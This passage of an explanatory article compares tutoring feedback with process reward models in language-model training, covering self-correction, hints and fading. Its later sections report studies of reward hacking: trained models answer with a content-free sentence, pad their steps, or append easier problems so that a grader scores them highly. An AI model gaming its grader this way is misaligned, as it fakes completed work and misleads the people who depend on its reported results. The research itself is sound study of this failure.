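| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
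| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Repaired solutions are probably longer and come from harder problems, which could explain some of the gap. Even so, a process reward model (PRM) that rejects nearly three-quarters of them would be unreliable for evaluating a model that checks its work.

The labelling rule is only part of the explanation. When Yang, He and colleagues trained a PRM on Lightman and colleagues' labels, which stop at the first error, it was too lenient with long solutions. It accepted 96% of the correct steps, but more than a third of the steps it accepted were wrong. Its training data presumably contained few steps that came after a mistake, whether correct or incorrect. The published MathShepherd model was too strict, accepting only 38% of correct steps.

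Their own PRM, trained with the fourth rule, accepted 81% of correct steps, and 85% of the steps it accepted were correct. When it chose among 64 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, it picked a correct answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it tied for first with eight correct answers.

The study trained two process reward models on the same solutions, one with its own labels and one with labels based on continuations. The first model led to 78.6% correct answers on the 500 problems and the second to 76.0%. But the study's labels came from a reasoning model that judged every step, so the gain could have come entirely from a better labeller, not from the rule about repairs.

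### What the labels reward

Suppose a PRM gives 0.95 to each line it approves and 0.05 to each line it rejects. Under the second rule, the repaired fence solution scores 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. A four-line solution that sticks with five posts gets the same scores, so the repair adds no reward, however the developer combines the scores. A policy trained on these scores alone would learn to avoid the first mistake but not to look for it afterwards.

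Under the fourth rule, the repaired solution scores 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, and how much the repair is worth depends on the arithmetic:

| Way of combining the scores | No errors | Error repaired | Error left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Last line only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When the reward is the product of the step scores, the policy loses almost all of it for one slip, even if it corrects the slip at once. Yang, He and colleagues use the last line's score instead, so the policy loses nothing if it fully corrects the slip. This standard is close to Mathan and Koedinger's intelligent novice, while the product sets the standard of an expert who makes no errors.

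Developers can also leave successful solutions alone. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a scheme in which a right answer always earns a reward of 1. Only when the answer is wrong does another model look for the first mistake. If the first m of s steps are correct, the reward is

1 / (1 + exp(β × m/s + γ))

where β and γ are settings that the developer chooses. With a negative β, a longer sound beginning earns more. The repaired fence solution gets full marks under this scheme, but so does the one with two cancelling errors.

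These are predictions about what a policy would learn from each set of rewards. Yang, He and colleagues used their PRM to choose among solutions and steps, which can't show whether a policy trained on the PRM's scores would check its own work more often.

### Self-checking without step labels

Some models check their work even though nobody has labelled their steps. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained while developing its released model, R1. R1 first learned from thousands of example solutions, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so R1-Zero is the clearer example. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, explains that R1-Zero skipped this stage and was rewarded only for right answers and a required format. During training it began to reconsider earlier steps, though DeepSeek's researchers had not taught it to.

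When an attempt contains a mistake but repairs it and reaches the right answer, the algorithm rewards the whole attempt by making all of its tokens more likely, including the ones that expressed doubt. This explains why self-correction would spread during training, but not where the first repairs came from. The underlying model had already learned from a great deal of human writing, in which people correct themselves, so the training may have made an existing habit more common.

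DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models (PRMs), which score each step of a solution, and decided against them. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step is right, since automatic labels were unreliable and manual labeling was too slow to do at scale. They also expected the model being trained to exploit the PRM, and retraining the PRM would have required more computation. They acknowledged that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers.

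A model can check its work often and still correct few errors. Reasoning models often keep writing after they reach an answer, and *First Try Matters* (2025) examines what eight of them gained from it. In most cases, fewer than 2% of these later reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. However, the count begins only at the first complete answer, so it would miss an earlier correction, such as a model writing "5 posts" and fixing it in the next line. The first answer came later on harder problems, so the count may miss more corrections there.

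*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, measures this more directly, though in models that judge other models' solutions. A judge writes out its thoughts, labels each step, then gives a verdict on the whole solution, and is rewarded only for the verdict. The researchers trained judges on 3,200 solutions and tested them on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none.

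| Judge, with 4 billion parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 | 85.2 |

Each judge is scored out of 100, with credit for both kinds of success. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 79 without special training for the task.

The researchers also derived a condition for this to work. The information that the judge's written thoughts carry about the steps is at least

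H(D | R) − H(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The first term is how uncertain the verdict, D, is given R, the judge's first impression of the solution. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate, Pₑ. The third is how uncertain the verdict would remain if the judge also knew the correct label, Y, of every step. Suppose the two possible verdicts are equally likely given R, so the first term is 1 bit, and the trained judge is right 90% of the time, so the second is 0.47 bits. If knowing the correct step labels would leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, the thoughts must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If it would leave 0.6 bits, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee that the thoughts contain any information about the steps.

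Mathematics is more like the first case, and agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to get something done, are more like the second. An agent can fail because it never looked something up, even if none of the steps it took was clearly wrong. On these tasks, training raised the judges' accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average, and one judge got worse on one of the four tests.

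Rewarding the verdict can also go wrong in mathematics. With an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the verdicts kept improving while the step labels peaked early and then got worse. The researchers suspect that the model learned to reach the verdict without checking carefully. Better error-finding also did little to help the thinking judge choose among eight solutions to each problem. Its choices were right 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after.

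### Training on mistakes and repairs

A developer could try to teach self-correction by training a model to imitate solutions that contain a mistake and its correction. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) explains why this didn't work well for the team behind SCoRe, an earlier method. The recorded corrections addressed mistakes that the model being trained no longer made, or had never made, so it didn't learn to correct its own. SCoRe instead used reinforcement learning in which the model corrected its own new attempts.

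This is the same problem that arises when a learner copies an expert's driving, except that here the learner copies corrections. *Failure Profiling* tries to solve it with fewer resources by keeping imitation but selecting corrections that branch off at points the student model could plausibly reach by itself.

Wrong solutions can be useful even when nobody corrects them. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that training on them improved results on subjects outside the training data, and attributes this to their variety. Wrong solutions to mathematics and general-knowledge questions contained 22 subtypes of error, often alongside correct steps, while correct solutions tended to follow the same few templates.

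Solutions that contain errors may help a model learn because their wording is familiar, rather than because of the errors. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that flawed solutions written by language models could improve reasoning more than correct solutions written by people. It proposes that this happened because the model-written text was closer to what the model in training would have written. Rewording the human solutions to sound more like the model also improved results, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from familiar phrasing. An experiment on whether repairing errors helps models learn would therefore need a comparison group trained on equally familiar solutions without mistakes.

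*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) trains a model to correct errors in its internal computation rather than in written text. As the model computes, the training procedure occasionally replaces some of its internal values with random ones. The model can do well only if it learns to detect and correct them. The aim is to handle problems longer than any in training, where at least one error is almost certain. Because the errors are introduced into the model's own computation, they can't be mistakes that only another model would make, but they may still differ from the ones this model makes naturally.

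### Could a model lose practice?

A trained model doesn't lose a skill through disuse, as people can, but it can go through training without practicing the skill. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what appears in the model's attempts, and Uesato and colleagues' step-by-step selection leaves few corrected errors in those attempts.

Such training could even weaken a model's existing habit of checking its work. The probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1, so making one continuation more likely makes others less likely. Suppose that after a typical line, a model continues 90% of the time and stops to check 10% of the time. If training on uninterrupted solutions raises the chance of continuing to 97%, the chance of checking falls to 3%. The lines in those solutions were all sound, so they didn't need checking. Only a test could show whether the model would also check less after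 a wrong line.

The other explanation for students, that they benefit from reasoning about why an error is wrong, has an apparent parallel in the September 2026 study. Training raised the judge's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning, but by only 0.7 when it gave just the labels. Erroneous examples likewise help students more when they explain the error, but the cause may be different. Explaining an error may help students understand it, while written reasoning at least adds variety to the judge's attempts, which the training algorithm learns from by comparing them. Without written reasoning, the judge gave almost the same output every time.

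Researchers could test whether step feedback can suppress self-correction by training two copies of a model with PRMs that differ only in whether they give credit for correcting mistakes. Both copies would then solve unfamiliar problems without feedback from the PRMs. If the copy that got no credit for corrections made as many mistakes as the other but corrected fewer of them, its training would have deprived it of the practice that the spreadsheet tutor was built to protect.

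## How much support to give, and when to withdraw it

The spreadsheet tutor's hint about the dollar sign helps a student who has never copied a formula, but a student who has copied hundreds has to stop and read something they already know. Educational psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect, in which support that helps novices stops helping people who know more about the task, and sometimes leaves them worse off. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* uses "expertise" to mean knowledge of one narrow kind of task, not professional mastery, so a student who has solved a dozen fence problems could count as an expert at them.

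Support is broader than feedback, since it includes worked solutions and hints that a learner can get before attempting anything.

### Why help can hold back students who know more

One explanation is memory load. A novice has to keep the length, the gaps, the posts and the price in mind without knowing how they fit together, and a worked solution shows what to attend to. An experienced student remembers the whole pattern, which leaves mental capacity to spare. A second explanation is redundancy, since the worked solution contains nothing new for the experienced student, who still has to read it and reconcile it with their own method. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* adds a third explanation based on motivation, which is that help can make a novice feel more competent, but an experienced student may feel that it takes away their freedom.

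The same article reports the results of a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 176 effects from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Students with little prior knowledge learned more with high support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with more prior knowledge learned more with low support, by 0.428.

The two effects are nearly the same size. Either would move an average student to about the 67th to 69th percentile of the group with the less suitable support. Learning and the Brain gives no margins of error, so it is unclear whether the two estimates are equally certain. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few of the studies took place in primary schools. No exact line separates low from high prior knowledge, so the averages are hard to apply to a particular student.

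Fyfe, Rittle-Johnson and DeCaro tested feedback in two experiments with second- and third-graders. The children solved twelve unfamiliar equations with numbers on both sides of the equals sign, then had a short lesson. After each equation, a child got no feedback, feedback on the answer, or feedback on the method. Children who knew no correct method beforehand learned more with feedback, while those who already knew one learned more without it.

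Fleischer, Noglik and colleagues (2025), in *Does Student Learning Rate Depend on Feedback Type and Prior Knowledge?*, expected prior knowledge to matter in a similar way for 61 new university students. The students spent an hour with StoichTutor, a program that teaches how to calculate the quantities in chemical reactions. The researchers used 3,670 logged steps to estimate how each kind of message changed a student's odds of getting later steps right.

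| Message | Change in odds per message | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that a step is right (rarely, that it is wrong) | +12% | +8% to +17% |
| Corrects an error directly | +1% | −28% to +41% |
| Draws attention to an error with a question or clue | −4% | −11% to +3% |
| Explains the next step | −12% | −19% to −5% |
| Hints at an error | −27% | −46% to 0% |

For a student with an even chance of success, a 12% change in the odds raises the chance to about 53% or lowers it to about 47%. The estimates were similar for students in the upper and lower halves of the class by pre-test score. Next-step messages were associated with 11% lower odds in the upper half and 13% lower odds in the lower half.

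These results don't show that hints slow students down. Messages such as "Well done!" nearly always followed correct steps, while other messages mostly followed errors or requests for help. Students who struggle with a skill see more hints and are likely to go on struggling, so hints could look harmful even if they had no effect. Fleischer and colleagues acknowledge that differences in students' performance may explain the pattern. All the students were also on a preparatory course, so even the stronger half may not have known enough for the help to be redundant.

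### Removing worked steps one at a time

If the right amount of support depends on what a learner knows, it should shrink as they learn. Fading is the planned version of this. A teacher could fade the fence solution over four problems:

1. The student studies a complete solution.
2. For a new fence, the solution gives the number of gaps and posts, and the student works out the cost.
3. For the next fence, it gives only the number of gaps.
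4. The student solves the last problem alone.

Renkl, Atkinson, Maier and Staley (2002) compared fading with a more abrupt method, in which students studied a complete example and then solved a complete problem. In one classroom experiment and two laboratory experiments, students with faded examples did better, at least on near-transfer problems. They made fewer errors while learning, which seemed to account for part of the benefit. Removing the last steps first, as in the fence sequence, worked better than starting with the first steps.

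Fading takes away help with the work, so it differs from giving feedback less often, which had no reliable benefit in the meta-analyses of motor learning.

### Giving a model half the solution

Developers of language models have their own reason to start with support, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. Suppose a solution has two halves, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of getting each half right. It will solve the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If the prompt contains the first half, the model will succeed about once in 100. In a group of 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 0.16% to 15%.

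Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *QuestA*, used this idea to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

1. They took 220,000 mathematics problems with written solutions and kept the 26,000 hardest.
2. They added the first half of the solution to each prompt and kept only the problems that the model then solved at most four times in eight.
3. They trained the model for 100 rounds, with rewards only for right answers.
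4. They cut the given part to the first quarter, filtered the problems again, and trained for another 1,900 rounds.

In the fence problem, half of the solution would give the model the number of gaps and posts, and a quarter would give it only the number of gaps. The model got no process feedback and took every test without hints.

| Training, 2,000 rounds | Average on five sets of competition problems |
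|---|---|
| None | 53.14% |
| No hints | 60.44% |
| First half of the solution throughout | 60.26% |
| First half, then first quarter | 63.26% |

The model that was always given half the solution as a hint did no better than the model without hints. The model whose hints shrank did better than both, and after 1,100 rounds it had already passed the final score of the model without hints.

The first quarter of the solution helped little, however. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 3,812 of the 26,000 problems without a hint, on 3,155 with the first quarter and on only 143 with the first half. The successful schedule therefore gave strong support briefly and weak support for a long time. Li and colleagues also tried removing the last quarter and saw no significant improvement. They didn't compare the schedule with going straight from half the solution to none, so their results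 support withdrawing help but don't show that withdrawing it gradually is better.

Too much support can also waste training. With half the solution, the model solved 68% of the problems on all eight attempts, and the model learns nothing under GRPO from a group in which every attempt succeeds. Training on problems that are only slightly harder may even do harm. A copy trained on problems it already solved in seven or eight of eight attempts later solved fewer problems than the original model when both had many attempts at each. This resembles redundancy in students, but the cause is different. Hints that make a problem easy leave the model with little to learn, and repeated training on easy problems can make its attempts more alike.

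### Which help to give

A hint that gives a solution only up to a fixed point may leave out the only difficult step. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) compares StepHint, which in the version tested gives the first 25% of the steps, with PieceHint, which tries to select the steps that block the model's progress. These often come in the middle of the solution. With the same model and training problems, PieceHint averaged 62.6% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 58.8% for StepHint.

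Hints can also describe the solution without supplying its text. In *Scaf-GRPO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) prepared three kinds of hint for each problem: the concept needed, a plan, and a concrete calculation. For the fence, these might be "count both ends", "find the number of gaps before the number of posts" and "20 ÷ 4 = 5". The model works alone for the first 15% of training, because some problems that seem too hard at first become solvable with practice. After that, if every attempt at a problem fails, the model gets the most abstract hint first and more concrete ones only as needed. A successful hinted attempt then replaces one of the failures. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar system with five levels of hint, from naming the core concept to giving the full solution.

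With Scaf-GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.9% on seven sets of mathematics problems, compared with 45.2% after ordinary GRPO. When hints were available from the start of training, its average was 9.2% lower, at about 46%. When it received the most concrete hints without first trying less concrete ones, it scored 48.4%. Both results suggest that help is less useful when the model could have managed with less. They are the closest these experiments come to showing an expertise reversal within one model.

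### Models that come to need their hints

A model can also become dependent on hints. In *ADHint*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) put hinted and unhinted attempts at the same problem into one GRPO group, as several earlier methods had done. As training went on, scores on hinted attempts kept rising while scores on unhinted ones collapsed. The model got better at finishing partial solutions it was given, but eventually lost the ability to solve problems alone.

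This can happen because GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group average. Suppose three out of four hinted attempts succeed and all four unhinted attempts fail. The average is 0.375, so every unhinted attempt is below it. Training then makes the unhinted attempts less likely, including any good steps in them. It also makes the successful hinted attempts more likely, including, under the usual method, the text of the hint.

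Zhang, Tan and colleagues changed both the hints and the credit. The more often the model fails a problem alone, the more of the solution it gets, so support shrinks problem by problem as it improves. They also multiply the credit for a success by

(average score of all attempts) / (average score of attempts of the same kind)

and divide the blame for a failure by the same ratio. If one of four unhinted attempts succeeds and three of four hinted ones do, the overall average is 0.5. The unhinted success then counts double (0.5 / 0.25), and each hinted success counts two-thirds (0.5 / 0.75). If all the unhinted attempts fail, they get no blame at all.

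A different remedy is to choose hints that the model is less likely to rely on. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a model stuck on an equation. "Try factoring the left-hand side" suggests something it might have thought of itself, while writing out the factors does the important step for it. They measure the difference by hint reliance, ρ, which compares how likely the model is to write its correct hinted solutions with and without the hint:

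ρ = average of ln(probability with the hint / probability without it)

They prove that the model's chance of solving the problem alone is at least

(chance with the hint) × exp(−ρ)

Suppose the hint raises the chance of success to 50%. If correct solutions are typically three times as likely with the hint, the model can already solve the problem alone at least 17% of the time. If they are typically 100 times as likely, that minimum falls to 0.5%. In practice, the researchers divide each solution's reliance by its length to keep long solutions from dominating, so the guarantee doesn't apply exactly to the number they use.

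They trained a second model to write the hints. Its reward was highest when about half the hinted attempts succeeded and the first model relied little on the hints. Without the penalty for reliance, the second model wrote longer hints that set up the algebra, and the first model relied on them increasingly. With the penalty, the hints became shorter and more general, but not always better. For a problem about the shorter diagonal of a trapezium, where the correct answer is exactly 25, the hint described a triangle "yielding a result just above 25".

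Researchers also disagree about what the model should learn from solving a problem with a hint. Scaf-GRPO trains the model to make the solution more likely when the hint is present, so the model improves without the hint only if that learning carries over. Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, instead make the solution more likely given the question alone, because the model will later see only the question. Zhang, Wu and colleagues report that a mismatch of this kind made their training unstable.

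### Tests without hints, in other subjects

Three of the methods, all trained only on mathematics, also had tests in other subjects. None of the models had hints in these tests.

| Method | Compared with | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaf-GRPO, 7 billion parameters | Ordinary GRPO | 45.2% → 50.9% | 32.3% → 37.3% (science) |
| Xia and colleagues, 7 billion | Ordinary GRPO | 41.1% → 44.2% | 47.4% → 51.0% (science and general knowledge) |
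| QuestA, 1.5 billion | The model before this training | 36.3% → 42.8% | 18.0% → 18.8% (science, logic and programming) |

The improvement carried over to other subjects in the first two cases, but barely in the third. QuestA's comparison is also the least informative, because the gain includes whatever the model would have learned from the same training without hints. Scaf-GRPO's five-point gain in science comes from about ten questions, with one attempt at each.

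The rankings change from one study to another. Xia and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier paper in which Scaf-GRPO did no better in mathematics than ordinary GRPO (41.0% against 41.1%). Zhang, Tan and colleagues found that, on problems that included pictures, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.6% when trained with StepHint and 56.5% with ordinary GRPO. StepHint might have scored higher if its designers had run it, since a team testing its own method has little reason to tune a rival's carefully. Even so, giving hints is clearly not enough to ensure that a model learns to work without them.

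### Does step feedback help weak models more?

The expertise reversal effect suggests that weak models might gain more than strong ones from detailed help. The results so far for hints don't show this. Scaf-GRPO raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 3.9 points and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family by 5.7. ADHint added 2.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 2.1 at 7 billion. But Scaf-GRPO gives hints only on problems the model fails, and ADHint gives shorter hints on easier problems, so a strong model gets little help it doesn't need. An expertise reversal would be more likely if every model got the same hints on every problem.

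The evidence on process feedback is even thinner. Palandye and colleagues suggest that step rewards matter especially for small models, which may be unable to correct themselves when they learn only whether the answer was right. Their ten-point gain is consistent with that, but it comes from one small model, so it can't show how the gain changes as models get stronger.

Uesato and colleagues trained a much larger model, which did about as well with either kind of reward, but they also used a different training algorithm and outcome reward, so size may not be the reason. And Liu and colleagues found that small models don't always benefit from step feedback.

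A proper comparison would need several models from one family, with one copy of each trained on process rewards and another on outcome rewards under otherwise identical conditions. Researchers would also have to measure how many of the training problems each model could solve beforehand, because size alone is a poor measure of strength. After QuestA training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 63% on competition problems, compared with 58% for an older model with 32 billion parameters.

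The experiment would also have to account for how much room each model has to improve. Nath and colleagues trained five models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with outcome rewards. The smallest began with 3,195 unsolved test problems and the largest with 1,532, and each learned to solve about a quarter of its own. The smallest therefore gained about twice as many problems as the largest, roughly 800 against 380, but the same share of those it had left to solve. Training every model on the same problems would cause a similar difficulty, since a strong model might find nearly all of them easy. The experiment would need one set of problems shared by all the models and another matched to each model's ability.

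Process feedback may also seem to help strong models less only because the step scores are less accurate for them. A process reward model that reliably finds a weak model's mistakes may miss those of a strong one. Scores checked against known correct steps would avoid this problem, but they could penalise a strong model for taking a different route.

Finally, each combination would need several training runs to show whether the gain from process feedback differs between models. If the gains are equally uncertain, the difference between two of them is about 1.4 times as uncertain as either one. Detecting a difference half as large as the gain would then take about eight times as many runs as detecting the gain.

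## When the learner satisfies the grader instead of solving the problem

A student who can't solve the fence problem can still get the number of posts marked right by doing what researchers call gaming the system. If the tutoring program responds to every entry, the student can type 1, 2, 3 and so on until 6 turns green. If the program gives hints, the student can click through them without reading until the last one, which contains the answer.

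In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues studied how common gaming was and whether students who did it learned less. They watched 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, use tutoring software for two lessons on scatterplots. An observer watched the students one at a time in a fixed order, for 20 seconds each, using peripheral vision so that the student wouldn't notice. This produced 563 observations, about eight per student.

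| Behaviour | Share of time | Students seen doing it | Correlation with final test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic conversation | 11% | 41% | −0.19 |
| Gaming the system | 3% | 24% | −0.38 |
| Inactivity | 3% | 21% | −0.08 |
| Other solitary activity, such as reading a magazine | 1% | 9% | −0.08 |

Only the correlation for gaming was statistically significant. It was about as strong as the correlation between students' prior knowledge and their final score (0.32). If gaming did harm only by using up lesson time, chatting should have done more harm, because students spent nearly four times as long on it.

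The students who gamed most also knew least at the start, which could explain part of their low scores. The eight students who gamed in more than a tenth of their observations averaged 8% before the lessons and 44% afterwards, while students who never gamed went from 49% to 78%. Baker and colleagues then compared the eight with 24 students who never gamed but had started just as low. Those students reached 68%. The 24-point gap is large, but with only eight students in one group it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10). Students who had already given up on the topic might also have both gamed more and learned less.

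Other tutoring programs have the same problem. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports that 10% to 40% of students game the system at least sometimes, depending on the program studied. According to *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, gaming the system also predicts lower state test scores and lower college enrolment.

### Correct steps without much learning

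*What Makes Problem-Solving Practice Effective?* (Borchers, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 97 ninth-graders practised linear graphs, partly with a tutor and partly on paper without feedback. With the tutor, students eventually got 99% of attempted steps right, compared with 49% on paper. But their test scores rose about as much either way, by 13 percentage points after tutor practice and 15 after paper practice.

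Results differed between the three units. In a unit on interpreting graphs, scores rose by 17 points with the tutor and by 27 on paper. A program that detects gaming from rapid guesses and hint requests flagged 27% of tutor steps in this unit, compared with 8% and almost none in the other two. Students in this unit chose answers from menus, which makes guessing quick, and the material was hard, since they had averaged 3.4% on it beforehand. Borchers and colleagues suspect that menus, immediate feedback and poor preparation together cause the harm, because other tutors with menus have worked well.

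Some of the research on reducing gaming also suggests that the lesson itself contributes to it. In the research project summary *Baker Choices in LE Space*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues found that differences between lessons predict gaming better than differences between students do. LearnLab's *Baker - Closing the Loop* reports that students game more when problems lack the extra text that writers usually add to make them interesting.

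LearnLab reports that making gaming harder worked less well because students found new ways to do it. Programs that detected gaming and responded to it reduced it, but they were hard to introduce widely. *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System* describes a program in which an animated character showed displeasure and set extra exercises on the material the student had skipped. Students gamed less, and those who got many of the exercises learned considerably more than gaming students usually do. The exercises made gaming a poor way to save time, however students did it.

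In all these studies, the tutor was right about the steps it approved. Six posts is the correct number, even if the student found it by counting upwards. The closest equivalent to this counting in a language model is choosing the best of many candidate steps, as Uesato and colleagues' system did. A model trained on a PRM's scores can also learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes by writing wrong steps that score well.

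### Training on a PRM's scores alone

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether ordinary training would lead a model to satisfy the grader instead of solving the problem. The researchers used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, a hard math competition for high-school students. The model's only reward was a PRM's score, but the researchers also tracked how many answers were right. They did one run with each of two published PRMs.

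| PRM | Score used as the reward | Reward during training | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Last step's score | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Never above 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Lowest step score | Reached 1.0 within 100 rounds | Fell to 0% |

With the Qwen PRM, the model ended up answering every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The PRM's developers had trained it to find the first wrong step, and that sentence has none because it contains no mathematics. With the Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of success, the model wrote elaborate solutions that were nearly all wrong.

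Tiwari and colleagues then checked how much of the Skywork reward depended on wording. They reworded the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it hadn't trained on, without changing the mathematics. In the fence problem, "That means 5 posts" might become "So the fence has 5 posts". A PRM that judges the reasoning should give both the same score.

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
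|---|---|
| From the untrained model | 0.246 |
| From the trained model | 0.641 |
| From the trained model, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the part that rewording removed to style.

Rewording ordinary solutions had a much smaller effect, lowering the scores from a larger version of the Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average. Training apparently led the model to use particular phrasings that the PRM overrated, and a test on ordinary solutions would have missed this. However, the two tests used PRMs of different sizes, so the 43% figure would be more reliable if the researchers had also reworded the untrained model's solutions and scored them with the smaller PRM.

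The remaining 57% of the gain came from content that the PRM scored higher even when it was reworded, but the reasoning wasn't necessarily better and the content could still be wrong. When the researchers inserted a false assumption into ordinary solutions, the larger Skywork PRM lowered its scores by only 0.15 on average. The Qwen PRM lowered them by 0.78, but its scores fell by just 0.07 when the researchers deleted the question and left only the solution.

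### Was there any accuracy to lose?

A model this small was unlikely to do well on AIME problems with any reward. In a run from *VeriGate* (May 2026), the same model trained on easier competition problems with rewards only for right answers, and it then solved none of the AIME 2024 problems. Tiwari and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that a PRM's score can rise without any improvement in accuracy, but not that another reward would have produced more right answers.

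The evidence of harm is clearer on problems the model could otherwise solve. In *VeriGate*, a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on the product of a PRM's step scores solved 31% of the school word problems in GSM8K, while a copy trained on right answers solved 71%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the two rewards gave almost the same result, at 92.0% and 92.3%, so training on a PRM alone doesn't always cause serious harm.

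Hard problems probably make the damage more likely. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, all 16 attempts in a GRPO group will be wrong about 85% of the time. The PRM will still give them different scores, even though none is correct. Those differences may reflect better partial work, but they may also reflect length, tone or layout, and GRPO strengthens whatever the higher-scoring attempts have in common. The students who gamed most were also working on material they knew little about. They may have guessed because thinking seemed hopeless or slow. This can happen in a model without any such motive, because the algorithm selects among its attempts by score.

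### Loopholes in the scoring rule

Even if every step score is accurate, the way the scores are combined can reward the wrong thing. Suppose a solution to the fence problem has these four lines:

1. 20 ÷ 4 = 5, so there are 5 gaps.
2. That means 5 posts.
3. 5 × 7 = 35.
4. The posts cost £35.

If a grader checks only whether each line follows from the one before, it marks only line 2 wrong, and the average score is 0.75. If the writer then splits each of the three correct lines into three smaller ones, nine of the ten lines are correct and the average rises to 0.90, but the answer is still £35.

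| Rule | Original four lines | After splitting | One empty sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Scoring a solution by the minimum or the product of its step scores stops the learner from raising the score by splitting its work into more lines, because one wrong line brings the score to zero no matter how many lines are right. But under both rules a sentence that contains no mathematics still gets full marks, and the Qwen run in *Reward Under Attack*, which used the minimum, ended with output of this kind.

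*ScalePRM*, from December 2025, reports what a 7-billion-parameter model learned to do under several rules. One rule gave a solution

0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (1 if the PRM accepts the whole solution, otherwise 0)

Under this rule, the model's solutions kept getting longer. *ScalePRM* shows two solutions to a problem about the number bases in which "17" divides "97". An early solution took 19 steps, and one from later in training took 39 to reach the same correct answer, 70. The first four steps of the later solution only state the need to understand the notation and convert the numbers. It also wrongly includes 14 in a list of divisors greater than 16, then rules it out two steps later.

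The extra steps raise the reward by only about 0.01, but GRPO can magnify that difference. If a PRM marks one step wrong in each solution, the share of correct steps is 18/19 in the short one and 38/39 in the long one, and the reward multiplies this share by 0.4. The version of GRPO in *ScalePRM* then divides the differences within a group by the group's standard deviation. If the PRM gives every attempt the same overall verdict, the attempts differ only in their share of correct steps. The division then makes even a difference of 0.01 count as much as the difference between an accepted and a rejected solution would in another group.

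Each of the other rewards had its own weakness:

- When the reward for each step was divided by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into a single step.
- When the reward was the PRM's verdict and the model could keep writing after its answer, it added an easier problem that it could solve. In one case, it gave 2.5 as the answer to a question about a walk that took 204 minutes, then multiplied a small matrix by −½, and the PRM gave it full marks.
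- When the reward was agreement among 16 attempts, the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

The language model also learned to exploit an outcome reward model by adding problems, although this took about 400 rounds of training instead of 50 to 100. Grading only the answer therefore doesn't prevent gaming when the grader is another trained model. The researchers blocked the added problems by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it, and used penalties to control the number of steps. These fixes, like measures that make gaming harder for students, address the strategies that designers already know about.

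### Rewarding progress

Rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of a right answer, which Jia and colleagues proved safe, also removes the incentive to split steps. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving the fence problem before it starts:

| Step | Chance of a right answer afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "There are 5 gaps" | 70% | +10 |
| "That means 5 posts" | 10% | −60 |
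| "5 × 7 = 35" | 5% | −5 |
| "The posts cost £35" | 0% | −5 |
| Total | | −60 |

If the model splits the first line into three, the parts might earn +3, +3 and +4, which still add up to +10, because the total depends only on the starting and final chances. Ending on an empty sentence doesn't help either, because the solution then has no answer and also gets −60, while a correct solution gets +40.

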